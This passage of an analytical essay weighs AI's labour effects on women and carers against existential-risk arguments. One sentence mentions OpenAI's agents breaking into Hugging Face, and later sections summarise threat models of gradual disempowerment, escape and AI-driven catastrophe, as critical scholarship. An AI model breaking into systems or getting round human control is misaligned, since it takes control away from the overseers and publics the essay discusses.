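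Suppose a clinic receptionist has ten tasks that each take the same time. A chatbot could halve the time she needs for four of them, such as writing reminder letters. It could do the same for another four, such as booking appointments, only with software that connects it to the clinic's diary. It could not speed up the last two, which include helping a patient out of a wheelchair. The first four tasks count fully and the next four count half, so her score is six out of ten, or 60 per cent. The actual figure for American receptionists is 58 per cent.

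This doesn't mean that the clinic will dismiss 60 per cent of its receptionists. If it uses only the chatbot, each receptionist saves a fifth of her time, so five of them save the equivalent of one full-time post. The clinic may then dismiss somebody, see more patients, or ask the receptionists to ring people who missed appointments, which nobody had time to do before. The exposure score is the same in every case. Manning and Aguirre describe exposure as often, at best, a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for AI to displace workers.

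Exposure scores are better at predicting where people will use AI. Manning and Aguirre cite a correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's predicted exposure and its workers' use of AI, though the two diverge in some fields, including healthcare.

The scores also leave out what workers want. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes an audit of 844 tasks in 104 occupations that asked 1,500 workers how much human involvement they would like to keep. It argues that scores without this information will overestimate displacement wherever workers control how they do their jobs. A lawyer usually has more of that control than a receptionist, so correcting the scores may lower predicted displacement more for professionals than for the office staff critics worry about.

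### Women's and men's exposure

The widest comparison comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, which revised its index of exposure to generative AI in 2025 with a Polish research institute. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that the researchers combined nearly 30,000 job descriptions with worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models. *Investment in digitalization and women's work* (Dogan, 2025) reports that they took a representative sample of 2,861 tasks from Poland's classification of occupations and mapped them to an international one. This makes it possible to compare countries, but a secretary in Lagos may not do the same tasks as one in Warsaw.

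| Share of jobs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to some degree, worldwide | 27.6 per cent | 21.1 per cent |
| In the most exposed category, worldwide | 4.7 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| In the most exposed category, high-income countries | 9.6 per cent | 3.5 per cent |

The last figure for men comes from Fortune (2025). Women's exposure is about 1.3 times, twice or nearly three times men's, depending on the row. The largest ratio applies to fewer than one in ten women's jobs in rich countries. The ILO's researchers expected AI to transform most exposed jobs and eliminate few, but warned that workers could end up with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less security.

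Women score higher mainly because so many of them do clerical and administrative work. In high-income countries 34 per cent of all jobs have some exposure, compared with 11 per cent in low-income countries, where fewer people work in offices. Dogan adds that the gap between the sexes is narrower in poorer countries, because few women there hold the jobs that AI affects most. In the least developed countries 94 per cent of working women are in informal work, and an index built around office tasks covers little of the work most of them do.

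Workers can be vulnerable even where little work is exposed to AI. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) separates work in which AI would mostly replace the worker from work in which it would mostly help. More informal economies have less exposed work overall, but AI would replace workers in a larger share of that exposed work. Worldwide, women are more concentrated than men in occupations where replacement is likely. Most clerical jobs fall into this group, while most care jobs are ones AI would help with.

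In March 2026 the ILO published a brief with more alarming numbers. It found that 29 per cent of female-dominated occupations were exposed, compared with 16 per cent of male-dominated ones. For the highest exposure categories, the figures were 16 and 3 per cent. These are shares of occupations, not workers, so an occupation with 5,000 members counts as much as one with 5 million. The brief also put exposure in high-income countries at 41 per cent, up from 34 per cent in the previous year's index. The ILO's announcement did not explain the increase, which may not reflect a year's growth in AI's reach.

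The gap is much smaller on some other measures. The OECD found that, on average across 22 mostly European countries, women and men have roughly the same overall exposure to AI. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, suggests why the results differ. Women are most exposed to language models, less to AI in general, and less still to image generators. A measure that covers all kinds of AI therefore tends to show a smaller gap than one built around chatbots, which do much of what a secretary does.

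People who repeat these figures often describe exposure as risk. UN Women's *The Gender Snapshot 2025* (2025) calls 27.6 per cent of women's employment "potentially exposed" to generative AI, but UN Women's website gives the same number, in large type, as the share of women's jobs "at risk". Danks (2026), writing in the Freedom Socialist newspaper, goes further and claims that women are "three times more likely to be replaced". That ratio probably comes from figures for the most exposed category in high-income countries, which compare the shares of women's and men's jobs in that category, not their chances of dismissal.

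### What the 86 per cent figure measures

In January 2026, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that 6.1 million American workers had both high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt if they lost their jobs. About 5.2 million of them, or 86 per cent, were women. These women made up 3.6 per cent of all workers in the study.

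The study covers 356 occupations, which together employ 95.9 per cent of the American workforce. Manning and Aguirre scored each occupation's adaptive capacity on four equally weighted measures: its workers' savings, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles; how well the occupation's skills transfer to other jobs; the density of employment where its workers live; and the share of them aged 55 or older, with a larger share lowering the score. They then ranked the occupations, weighting each by its number of workers.

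Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, including many software developers, lawyers and financial managers. The 6.1 million were in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Going by the published scores, only ten of the most exposed occupations are in that quarter, and three of them account for more than four-fifths of the workers: general office clerks, medical secretaries, and other secretaries and administrative assistants. So the 86 per cent mostly reflects who does routine office work in the United States.

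Others often leave out the second condition when they use the figure. The OECD's *AI Automation Poses Disproportionate Job Risk to Women in the US* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives 86 per cent as women's share of the jobs "most threatened by AI-driven automation". (The database carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.) The entry names translators and executive assistants as examples, but neither is among the ten occupations. Translators have very high exposure, at 82 per cent, but their adaptive capacity is slightly too high for them to qualify.

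CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* keeps the second condition but describes the exposed workers as those "most at risk of losing their jobs". Danks writes that "86% of job loss will be in administrative, office-based, knowledge-work positions". She doesn't name a source, but if this is the same figure, she presents the share of women in a group of workers as a forecast of where jobs will be lost.

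Manning and Aguirre say they do not predict displacement. Their index gives every worker in an occupation the same score, so it cannot show whether a woman would find it harder than a man to replace the same job. She could well find it harder, since someone who collects a child at three o'clock or lives near a parent who needs help can consider fewer jobs. Unpaid care is not one of the index's four parts. The evidence on adapting also comes mostly from local layoffs, after which other employers were still hiring, so it may be a poor guide to a year in which many offices cut clerical staff at once. The exposure scores are based on models of GPT-4's generation, which companies have since greatly improved.

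Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so a figure that feminists now quote about women's jobs came partly from within the AI risk debate. This counts slightly against the critics' claim that the debate neglects present labour, at least for paid office work.

### Employment, wages and hours since the chatbots arrived

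The best-known evidence of actual job losses concerns age. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen matched exposure scores with records from the American payroll company ADP in 2025 and found that employment fell more for young workers in the more exposed occupations. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

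A fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI could affect women more or men more. Secretaries and software developers are both highly exposed, but most secretaries are women, while women hold only 23 per cent of specialist computing jobs in OECD countries, according to Dogan. If employers have mainly stopped hiring junior programmers, the fall will have affected young men more, contrary to what the ILO's index implied.

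*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) follows five outcomes for American workers from 2017 to 2026. It compares the quarter of workers whose exposure rose most as AI improved with the quarter whose exposure rose least, and plots the gap by age and by education. A similar comparison of women and men in the same occupations, covering pay and hours as well as jobs, would be a good test of the claim that AI is already harming women's employment more than men's.

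Any such test has to allow for earlier losses. Between 2000 and 2019, Dogan reports, prime-age women in the United States lost 3.5 million administrative and assembly-line jobs, while men lost 1 million. This is the strongest precedent for the critics' fears, although some of those jobs may have moved abroad rather than been automated. The earlier losses also make new ones harder to interpret. If the number of secretaries had been falling by 2 per cent a year for two decades and fell by 2 per cent again in 2025, the latest fall could have happened without chatbots.

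Technology has not always reduced women's employment or pay. Dogan cites a study of Chinese manufacturing in which digital equipment increased women's employment and narrowed the wage gap. But researchers in Bangladesh and Viet Nam fear that automated garment factories will replace women who do routine manual tasks. *AI and jobs* describes American research from before ChatGPT that linked exposure to AI with higher wages and exposure to software and robots with lower wages.

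Vota (2026), in *Gender Productivity Paradox*, argues that disparities between women and men widen as AI raises output. But his own figures, from an analysis of 142 unnamed countries, show small improvements for women. For every rise of ten percentage points in what he calls female-centric AI adoption, women's participation in the labour force rises by 2.3 per cent and the wage gap narrows by 0.6 percentage points.

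The National Partnership for Women & Families' *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* cites polls in which women are less likely than men to report using AI at work, and warns that this could widen pay gaps. It also cites an analysis of ChatGPT accounts in which people with typically female names rose from 42 per cent of users in 2022–2024 to a slight majority by July 2025. Both findings could be true, since some women may use chatbots at home that their employers do not provide or allow at work.

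There is good evidence that some young people in jobs exposed to AI have become worse off, but hardly any that AI has so far reduced women's employment, pay or hours more than men's. A gap between women and men could still appear, because employers may cut hiring first and the jobs of long-serving clerks later.

### Who does the caring

The figures for unpaid care are much firmer. Dogan, citing UN Women, reports that women worldwide spend 2.5 times as many hours as men on domestic and care work, and the UN Women snapshot puts the ratio above four in Northern Africa and Western Asia. The *ILO Report* from OHS Reps, an Australian site for workplace safety representatives, puts women's share of unpaid care at three-quarters. This is close to the UN Women estimate, since a ratio of 2.5 to 1 gives women 71 per cent of the total.

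According to Dogan, unpaid care also kept 708 million women worldwide out of paid jobs in 2023, including 397 million aged 25 to 54. UN Women gives 379 million for that age group, so one of them probably swapped two digits. Either figure is far larger than the 6.1 million American workers in the adaptive-capacity study.

None of these figures measures an effect of AI. Women did most of the unpaid care long before language models existed, and critics who use the figures to show what AI is doing to women misuse them. The figures are better evidence for the omission claim, because a forecast of how automation will change people's lives leaves out much of women's work if it counts only paid jobs.

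It is nevertheless reasonable to worry that AI could make it harder to combine paid work with care, although this is a projection. Dogan cites studies in which the option of remote or freelance work raised women's likelihood of being in the labour force by 26 percentage points in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and by 24 points in Mexico. Many jobs that people can do on a laptop while a child sleeps, such as translation, are also highly exposed to language models. If AI removes these jobs, a woman who looks after her mother may leave paid work altogether, even where an office worker without caring duties finds another job.

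Paid care jobs seem less threatened. Manning and Aguirre describe child care as having low exposure, but suggest it could be affected indirectly. They write that if many displaced clerical workers moved into child care, this could change how vulnerable both occupations are. More applicants would tend to hold down wages in a field where they are often already low. A study that looked only at automation within child care would miss this effect.

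Nurses are more worried about losing control over decisions. Danks reports that National Nurses United, an American union, is seeking contracts that would let registered nurses overrule any AI decision and require hospitals to get the union's approval before installing AI. Even if a hospital replaces no nurses, a nurse may have to follow a program's recommendation about a patient whom only she can observe directly.

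### Where the saved time goes

Social reproduction theorists predict that when a machine saves time for a care company, part of the work will pass to relatives, whose hours nobody records. In what looks like an example, Vota writes that AI saved carers in Japanese elder-care facilities 22 minutes a day, and that this counts as efficiency although nobody asks who does the unpaid follow-up work at home.

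A reader, Gawain Kripke, asked where the Japanese figure came from, and the page shows no reply. It also isn't obvious what follow-up work anyone would do at home if the old people live in the facility. The claim would make more sense for day centres or for patients sent home early, but Vota doesn't say he means these.

Even a well-documented saving of 22 minutes would leave open the main question of who benefits. In a home with 30 carers, it would come to 11 hours a day. The manager could tell staff to spend that time talking to residents, or let them finish their notes during the shift instead of after it. She could also employ one fewer person, which would save the owner money.

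James Wright found in his fieldwork in Japan that robots created new maintenance tasks for care staff. This is better evidence because he watched what people did with the robots. But an ethnography of this kind is not designed to estimate how many hours of work moved from one group to another. Neither critics of the risk debate nor companies that promise to save carers time cite a study that estimates this for nursing or home care.

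The claim that AI in care shifts work on to women at home is plausible but unmeasured. Measuring it would not be especially difficult. Researchers could ask paid carers and relatives in, say, 40 households to keep time diaries for several weeks. They could then give a randomly chosen half of the households a monitoring device and repeat the diaries once the novelty had worn off. They would also need to record paid hours, wages and falls, since relatives might gladly accept an extra hour of work a week if it made a parent safer.

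### Sexualised deepfakes

Some feminist critics of the focus on extinction now point to another harm, violence against women. Janine Deselaers and Janet Heard add it to Gebru's list of neglected harms in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, where they write that the panic about rogue AI may be a distraction. They cite an Oxford Internet Institute study of deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people.

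In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 image-generating models that users of Civitai, a model-sharing site, had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A user can make such a model from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes.

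The study's other well-known number, that 96 per cent of the models target women, comes from a separate sample. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, judging gender mainly from names, and found that 2,008 depicted women. Deselaers and Heard report this correctly. The figure can't be assumed to hold for all the celebrity models, because nobody checked them all, though 97 of the 100 most downloaded ones also depicted women.

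These are counts of models, not of images or victims. Someone can download a model and make thousands of pictures with it, or none. Not every model had an openly sexual purpose. Users had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but Civitai forbids suggestive pictures of real people, which gives creators a reason to leave such tags off. The true share of models with a sexual purpose is probably higher, but it can't be determined from the tags.

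The harm is well established and falls overwhelmingly on women, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give little sign that fear of extinction leads people to neglect it. Deselaers and Heard are more persuasive when they ask why those most affected must still wait for help.

### Forecasts on both sides

Critics of the risk debate often present their own case as fact and the other side's as speculation. This is fair for deepfakes, the unequal division of unpaid care, and the conditions of data workers, whose contracts and illnesses researchers have documented. It is only partly true for women's office jobs. Statisticians can count secretaries, but scores of how exposed those jobs are to AI depend on a judgement about which tasks AI could do, and the claim that women will lose more jobs than men is a forecast.

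Still, the forecast about clerical jobs is much easier to check than a forecast of extinction. Office technology has removed clerical jobs before, and payroll records will show within a few years whether employers are cutting them faster. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines. A critic can therefore reasonably trust the clerical forecast more than Hinton's estimate of the chance that everyone will die. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss his estimate just because it is about the future while quoting the 86 per cent as if the jobs had already gone.

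The two forecasts also share some assumptions. Manning and Aguirre assume, in their exposure scores, that a language model can double a worker's productivity at a great many tasks. Hanna and Bender, who compare such models to Magic 8 Balls, can't easily accept that. Their complaint about workers rehired at lower pay to correct a machine's output suggests they could answer that employers sometimes replace people with software that does the job badly. That may be right, but it is a prediction about managers. The evidence for it would have to come from what employers did after they bought the software, which exposure scores don't measure.

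## Whether present harms and future catastrophe share causes and remedies

Some researchers think lost jobs could be part of how a catastrophe happens. In their view, AI could gradually deprive people of their wages, unions and influence over governments, until humanity lost control of its future without any machine seizing power. If they are right, some measures that help workers now would also reduce existential risk.

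Competition is the most obvious cause that present harms and future catastrophe might share. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company under that pressure may cut short its safety tests and press its contractors for cheaper, faster data labelling. The same race could then harm a rater in Nairobi and make an accident more likely. But clothing brands also squeeze their suppliers' staff without any race towards superintelligence. Ending the race would probably remove one cause of data workers' problems but very few of the causes of carers' problems, most of which are older than the AI industry.

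### Many small harms or one disaster

Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from Gebru's, which he did not think were "existentially serious". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, cites this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) as an example of a division she considers a mistake. She distinguishes two ways AI could ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when Bostrom's paper-clip machine takes over. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that make society less and less able to recover, until a further shock causes a collapse it can't reverse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

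In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made people distrust the news, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into wars.

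Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can spread. The pandemic does show that, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She gives no probability for her scenario and wants researchers to test the idea with simulations.

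Kasirzadeh's theory is less helpful to labour critics than it looks. A present harm counts towards accumulative risk only if it weakens something society needs in order to recover. Mass unemployment plausibly does, but a moderator's post-traumatic stress probably doesn't, however badly the employer treated her. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications. Her scenario includes workers who have lost their jobs but no data workers or carers, and it mentions the household mainly when criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors.

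### When institutions no longer need workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give labour a much larger part. (One of the colleagues is David Krueger, the advocate of a moratorium.) Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
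3. If AI does the work instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward behaviour that is bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The damage spreads, because a company that gains economic power can use it to change the law and gain more.
6. In the end people cannot command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

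Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. They note that wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments also need workers to pay taxes and staff the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to states funded by oil, which can give their citizens less attention.

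Strikes would put less pressure on governments and employers if AI did most of the work. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A week-long general strike would cost it at least 60 per cent of that week's revenue. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages supply only 10 per cent of revenue, the same strike would cost the government a sixth as much. Employers would also have less to fear, since they could replace strikers with AI systems.

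In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on shares or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy.

The argument is coherent, but it assumes that AI will replace human work on a scale far beyond anything in the employment data so far. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxes.

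### Work that never brought bargaining power

Wages and consumer spending both leave out unpaid work, which Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss. They mention that AI companions may offer people more affection and patience than other humans can, but this concerns receiving care rather than the work of providing it.

Unpaid carers are a difficult case for the second step. Every economy has needed them, and few have given them much power in return. States relied on women to bring up workers and soldiers during centuries when women could not vote. Federici explained this by arguing that people without a wage are in a poor position to bargain. A woman who looks after her father can strike only by leaving him unwashed, and no employer loses money that day. So institutions' need for people's work gives those people power only if they can withhold it.

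With that correction, the theory describes a loss that varies more from person to person. A secretary would lose bargaining power that an unpaid carer's work never gave her. Like many carers, the secretary might then rely on a relative's income or the state. The carer's present position is some evidence of how governments treat people who cannot threaten to stop working, but only partial evidence, because carers can vote and many live with someone who earns a wage.

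The argument also has consequences for children that Kulveit and colleagues do not draw out. They say governments invested in public education partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A government that needed neither would have less reason to pay for schools or nurseries. Fraser warned that capitalism wears out the families it depends on. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, capitalism might stop depending on families, and companies would then lose little by wearing them out.

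### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that societies would slide into disaster without serious opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing such a slide. He thinks they treat technology as the main force in history and leave out the social mechanisms that could change its course.

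One such mechanism is interpretation. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, people may act on what they expect of AI long before it arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI's development. Another mechanism is organised conflict, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, or when Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, opposed by people it has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge, because some, such as those in the European Union, have stronger protections for workers and may absorb job losses better.

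Some of this criticism is too harsh. Jedlička says that both papers include only feedback that makes matters worse, but Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulating crisis allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues mention strikes, boycotts and revolution, and argue that AI would make them less effective. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance is more likely to work while employers still need the people resisting, and neither side can show that it will come that early. Jedlička does not claim to have a predictive model, and accepts that society could drift for a long time before people revolted.

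He also writes about care, but as a relationship. He cites a study in which children became attached within days to robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. He expects such bonds to make some people defend AI and others rebel against it. His critique also leaves out unpaid work, since he does not ask who does the caring now or what would happen to her if a robot took over part of it.

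### Five remedies compared

Problems with different causes can still have the same remedy. One way to check is to ask how each proposal would affect a data worker, a home carer, and the chance that people lose control of AI. The table gives answers based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Remedy | Data worker | Home carer | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| International tools for pacing AI research | No direct benefit | No direct benefit | Lower, if governments use them |
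| Slower development by agreement among companies | May lose work | Little change | Lower, if companies keep the agreement |
| Enforcement of existing liability law | Compensation, often after years | Compensation if a device injures someone | Somewhat lower |
| Collective bargaining | Better pay and more time per task | Better terms if she is an employee | Slightly lower, or more if AI researchers bargain over safety |
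| Public funding of care | Help if she also looks after someone | Pay, or hours of relief | Almost unchanged |

*Pacing the Frontier* belongs in the first row. Its signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. The statement does not mention jobs or care.

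Amodei went further in his September essay, which called for slower progress whenever safeguards lag. A slowdown could reduce the danger that his employees described, but it might hurt data workers. Developers who train fewer models may buy fewer labels, and the redundancies at Sama in Nairobi show how quickly a contractor's staff lose their jobs when a client leaves. Demand for labels might not fall if laboratories spent the extra time on more human checking, but data workers would need the agreement to require that.

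Liability can in principle address both present harms and future catastrophe, as Khan's proposals and the Kenyan moderators' lawsuits show. But the moderators have waited since 2023 for a result, and liability is least effective at deterring the worst disasters. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose only $100 billion, even if it causes a hundred times more damage, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability is therefore a better remedy for injuries to workers and limited accidents than for existential risk.

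Collective bargaining can work faster. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, called it the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI (Fortune, 2026). His union was negotiating over a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a human one. The fee resembles a proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to tax AI revenue and subsidise human participation, though they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. Companies will try harder to avoid a rule when they could make more money by avoiding it.

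Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that staff at AI laboratories use the same methods against unsafe development. Skilled researchers are so scarce that a company can hardly replace a dozen of them. The article suggests that if OpenAI's managers ordered a design that was harder to monitor, the company's researchers could refuse and ask Anthropic's researchers to do the same. It argues that American antitrust law is more lenient towards deals between unions than between companies. Workers might then be able to agree to a slowdown without the antitrust exemption that, according to Khan, Amodei wanted for their employers.

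Data workers could not easily copy this. Contractors can replace most of them, and the article relies on the National Labor Relations Act, which excludes independent contractors and domestic workers employed by a family in its own home. So the people best placed to strike over AI safety are among the best-paid workers in the world, and even they may have little time, because their employers may soon need them less if AI research is as close to automation as *Pacing the Frontier* suggests.

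Public funding of care would help the home carer most and would do almost nothing to stop an AI system escaping from a laboratory. It is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest subsidising human work in key sectors, which could include care. They also warn that redistribution can worsen disempowerment, because people who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer needs them.

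A wage for care might partly avoid this problem. Suppose a government pays a million people a basic income and another million to look after the old. The carers can threaten to stop work, which would force the government to find replacements, but the people on the basic income have no work to withhold. Threatening to abandon patients is cruel, and many carers would refuse to do it, but paid carers can also organise, as Federici saw. They would lose this advantage if machines could provide acceptable care for less.

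### The pace of AI and who sets it

Slower AI development would protect only some of the jobs at risk. Suppose today's models could replace 20 of an insurance company's 100 clerks, and the next generation could replace another 30. A two-year halt to new models would protect the 30 for a while, but not the 20. It might even speed up their dismissal, if developers with nothing new to launch put more effort into selling their existing models. Protecting those 20 clerks would require rules about how employers use AI.

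Most unions are asking for rules of that kind. Hsu (2026) reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the AFL-CIO is not trying to block the technology. In its survey of 1,200 workers, 95 per cent wanted people, not AI, to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay. Shuler complained of companies using technology "without our input, without our control". A slowdown that executives agreed among themselves would not address that complaint.

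The proposals also differ over who should set the pace. The employees' statement gives that role to governments, starting with the American one. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The buy-in requirement would give a home carer some say, at least in theory. According to Rozen (2026), in *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions*, Sanders and another member of Congress, Greg Casar, want to halt tools capable of undermining the American government until a new agency exists to police them. Data workers in Kenya cannot vote in the United States, so they would depend on the international part of any such plan.

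Workers disagree about the pace of AI development when it affects construction. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has called on its 900,000 members to lobby against any moratorium on data centres, and one of its officials told Hsu that the union has contracts running for years. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the same conflict between building work now and the loss of other jobs later. A moratorium could slow the development of the most powerful systems by limiting their computing power, but electricians would lose work first.

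### Whether labour rules make AI safer

Some labour rules protect both jobs and human control. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that the Teamsters, who represent many lorry drivers, want a safety driver in every robotaxi. The rule would keep somebody employed who can take over the car. At the gathering it covers, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten asked Congress to ensure that a human being is in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". People who fear losing control of AI would say much the same.

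Rules against automated management are a less direct example. Nicolle Pillion answers calls from patients with urgent symptoms for a hospital in California. She told CBS News (*California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*) that software listens to her and tells her while she works that she lacks empathy. She fears it could distract staff from a patient's emergency. California unions were asking for nine laws on AI at work, including limits on automated discipline and dismissal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments stay tied to human needs partly because officials can use their judgement or refuse an order. A law that leaves decisions with people preserves a little of that freedom at work.

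But such rules can backfire. Employers must pay people minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI systems carry few comparable costs. Kulveit and colleagues list this difference among the pressures to replace people. If a new rule raises the cost of a rater from $15 to $20 an hour and an automated checker costs $16, a company that would have kept the rater may now replace her, which would weaken human oversight. A tax on the automated checker, or a requirement that a person do certain checks, would remove the incentive, so labour rules may need accompanying rules about AI.

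Labour law can do little to prevent sudden dangers. Better contracts for data workers would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Giving raters more time might expose some faults earlier, and protecting whistleblowers would help anyone who noticed a test going wrong. These gains are modest, and nobody has measured them.

### Alliances and refusals

Unions and risk campaigners have nevertheless begun to sign the same documents. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, and conservative and religious groups. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate it. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration's 34 principles fall under five themes, including keeping humans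 in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. Whittaker signed as an individual, though she had earlier criticised warnings about existential risk.

According to i-SCOOP's *The Pro Human AI Declaration*, the declaration warns of a race in which AI displaces people as caregivers, among other roles. That recognises care as something humans might lose, which the 2023 extinction statement did not do. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but said that some of its liability provisions still needed elaboration.

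Women's and carers' organisations, including the National Women's Law Center and Care in Action, signed the letter to Congress that the Economic Policy Institute published that spring. So did Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. The letter does not mention loss of control, so the risk campaigners were supporting labour's demands without having their own included. In September Shuler was due to speak in Washington alongside Sanders and Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of Trump, at an event about restricting AI.

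Other unions have found different allies. Two weeks after that event, Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reported that AI companies and unions had formed a group to work with governments on standards for data centres. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides, but argues that construction unions could still use their position to demand safety and job protection from AI companies. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that union leaders who welcome AI also face opposition from their own members.

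Some of the best-known critics, including Gebru's institute and the AI Now Institute, did not sign the letter, possibly only because nobody asked them. Gebru objects mainly to the companies, however, and an alliance between unions and independent campaigners would not require her to trust Amodei.

Unpaid carers have gained the least from these alliances so far. The letter to Congress does not ask for public money for care. A workplace law would not protect a woman who gave up her job to look after her father, because she has no employer.
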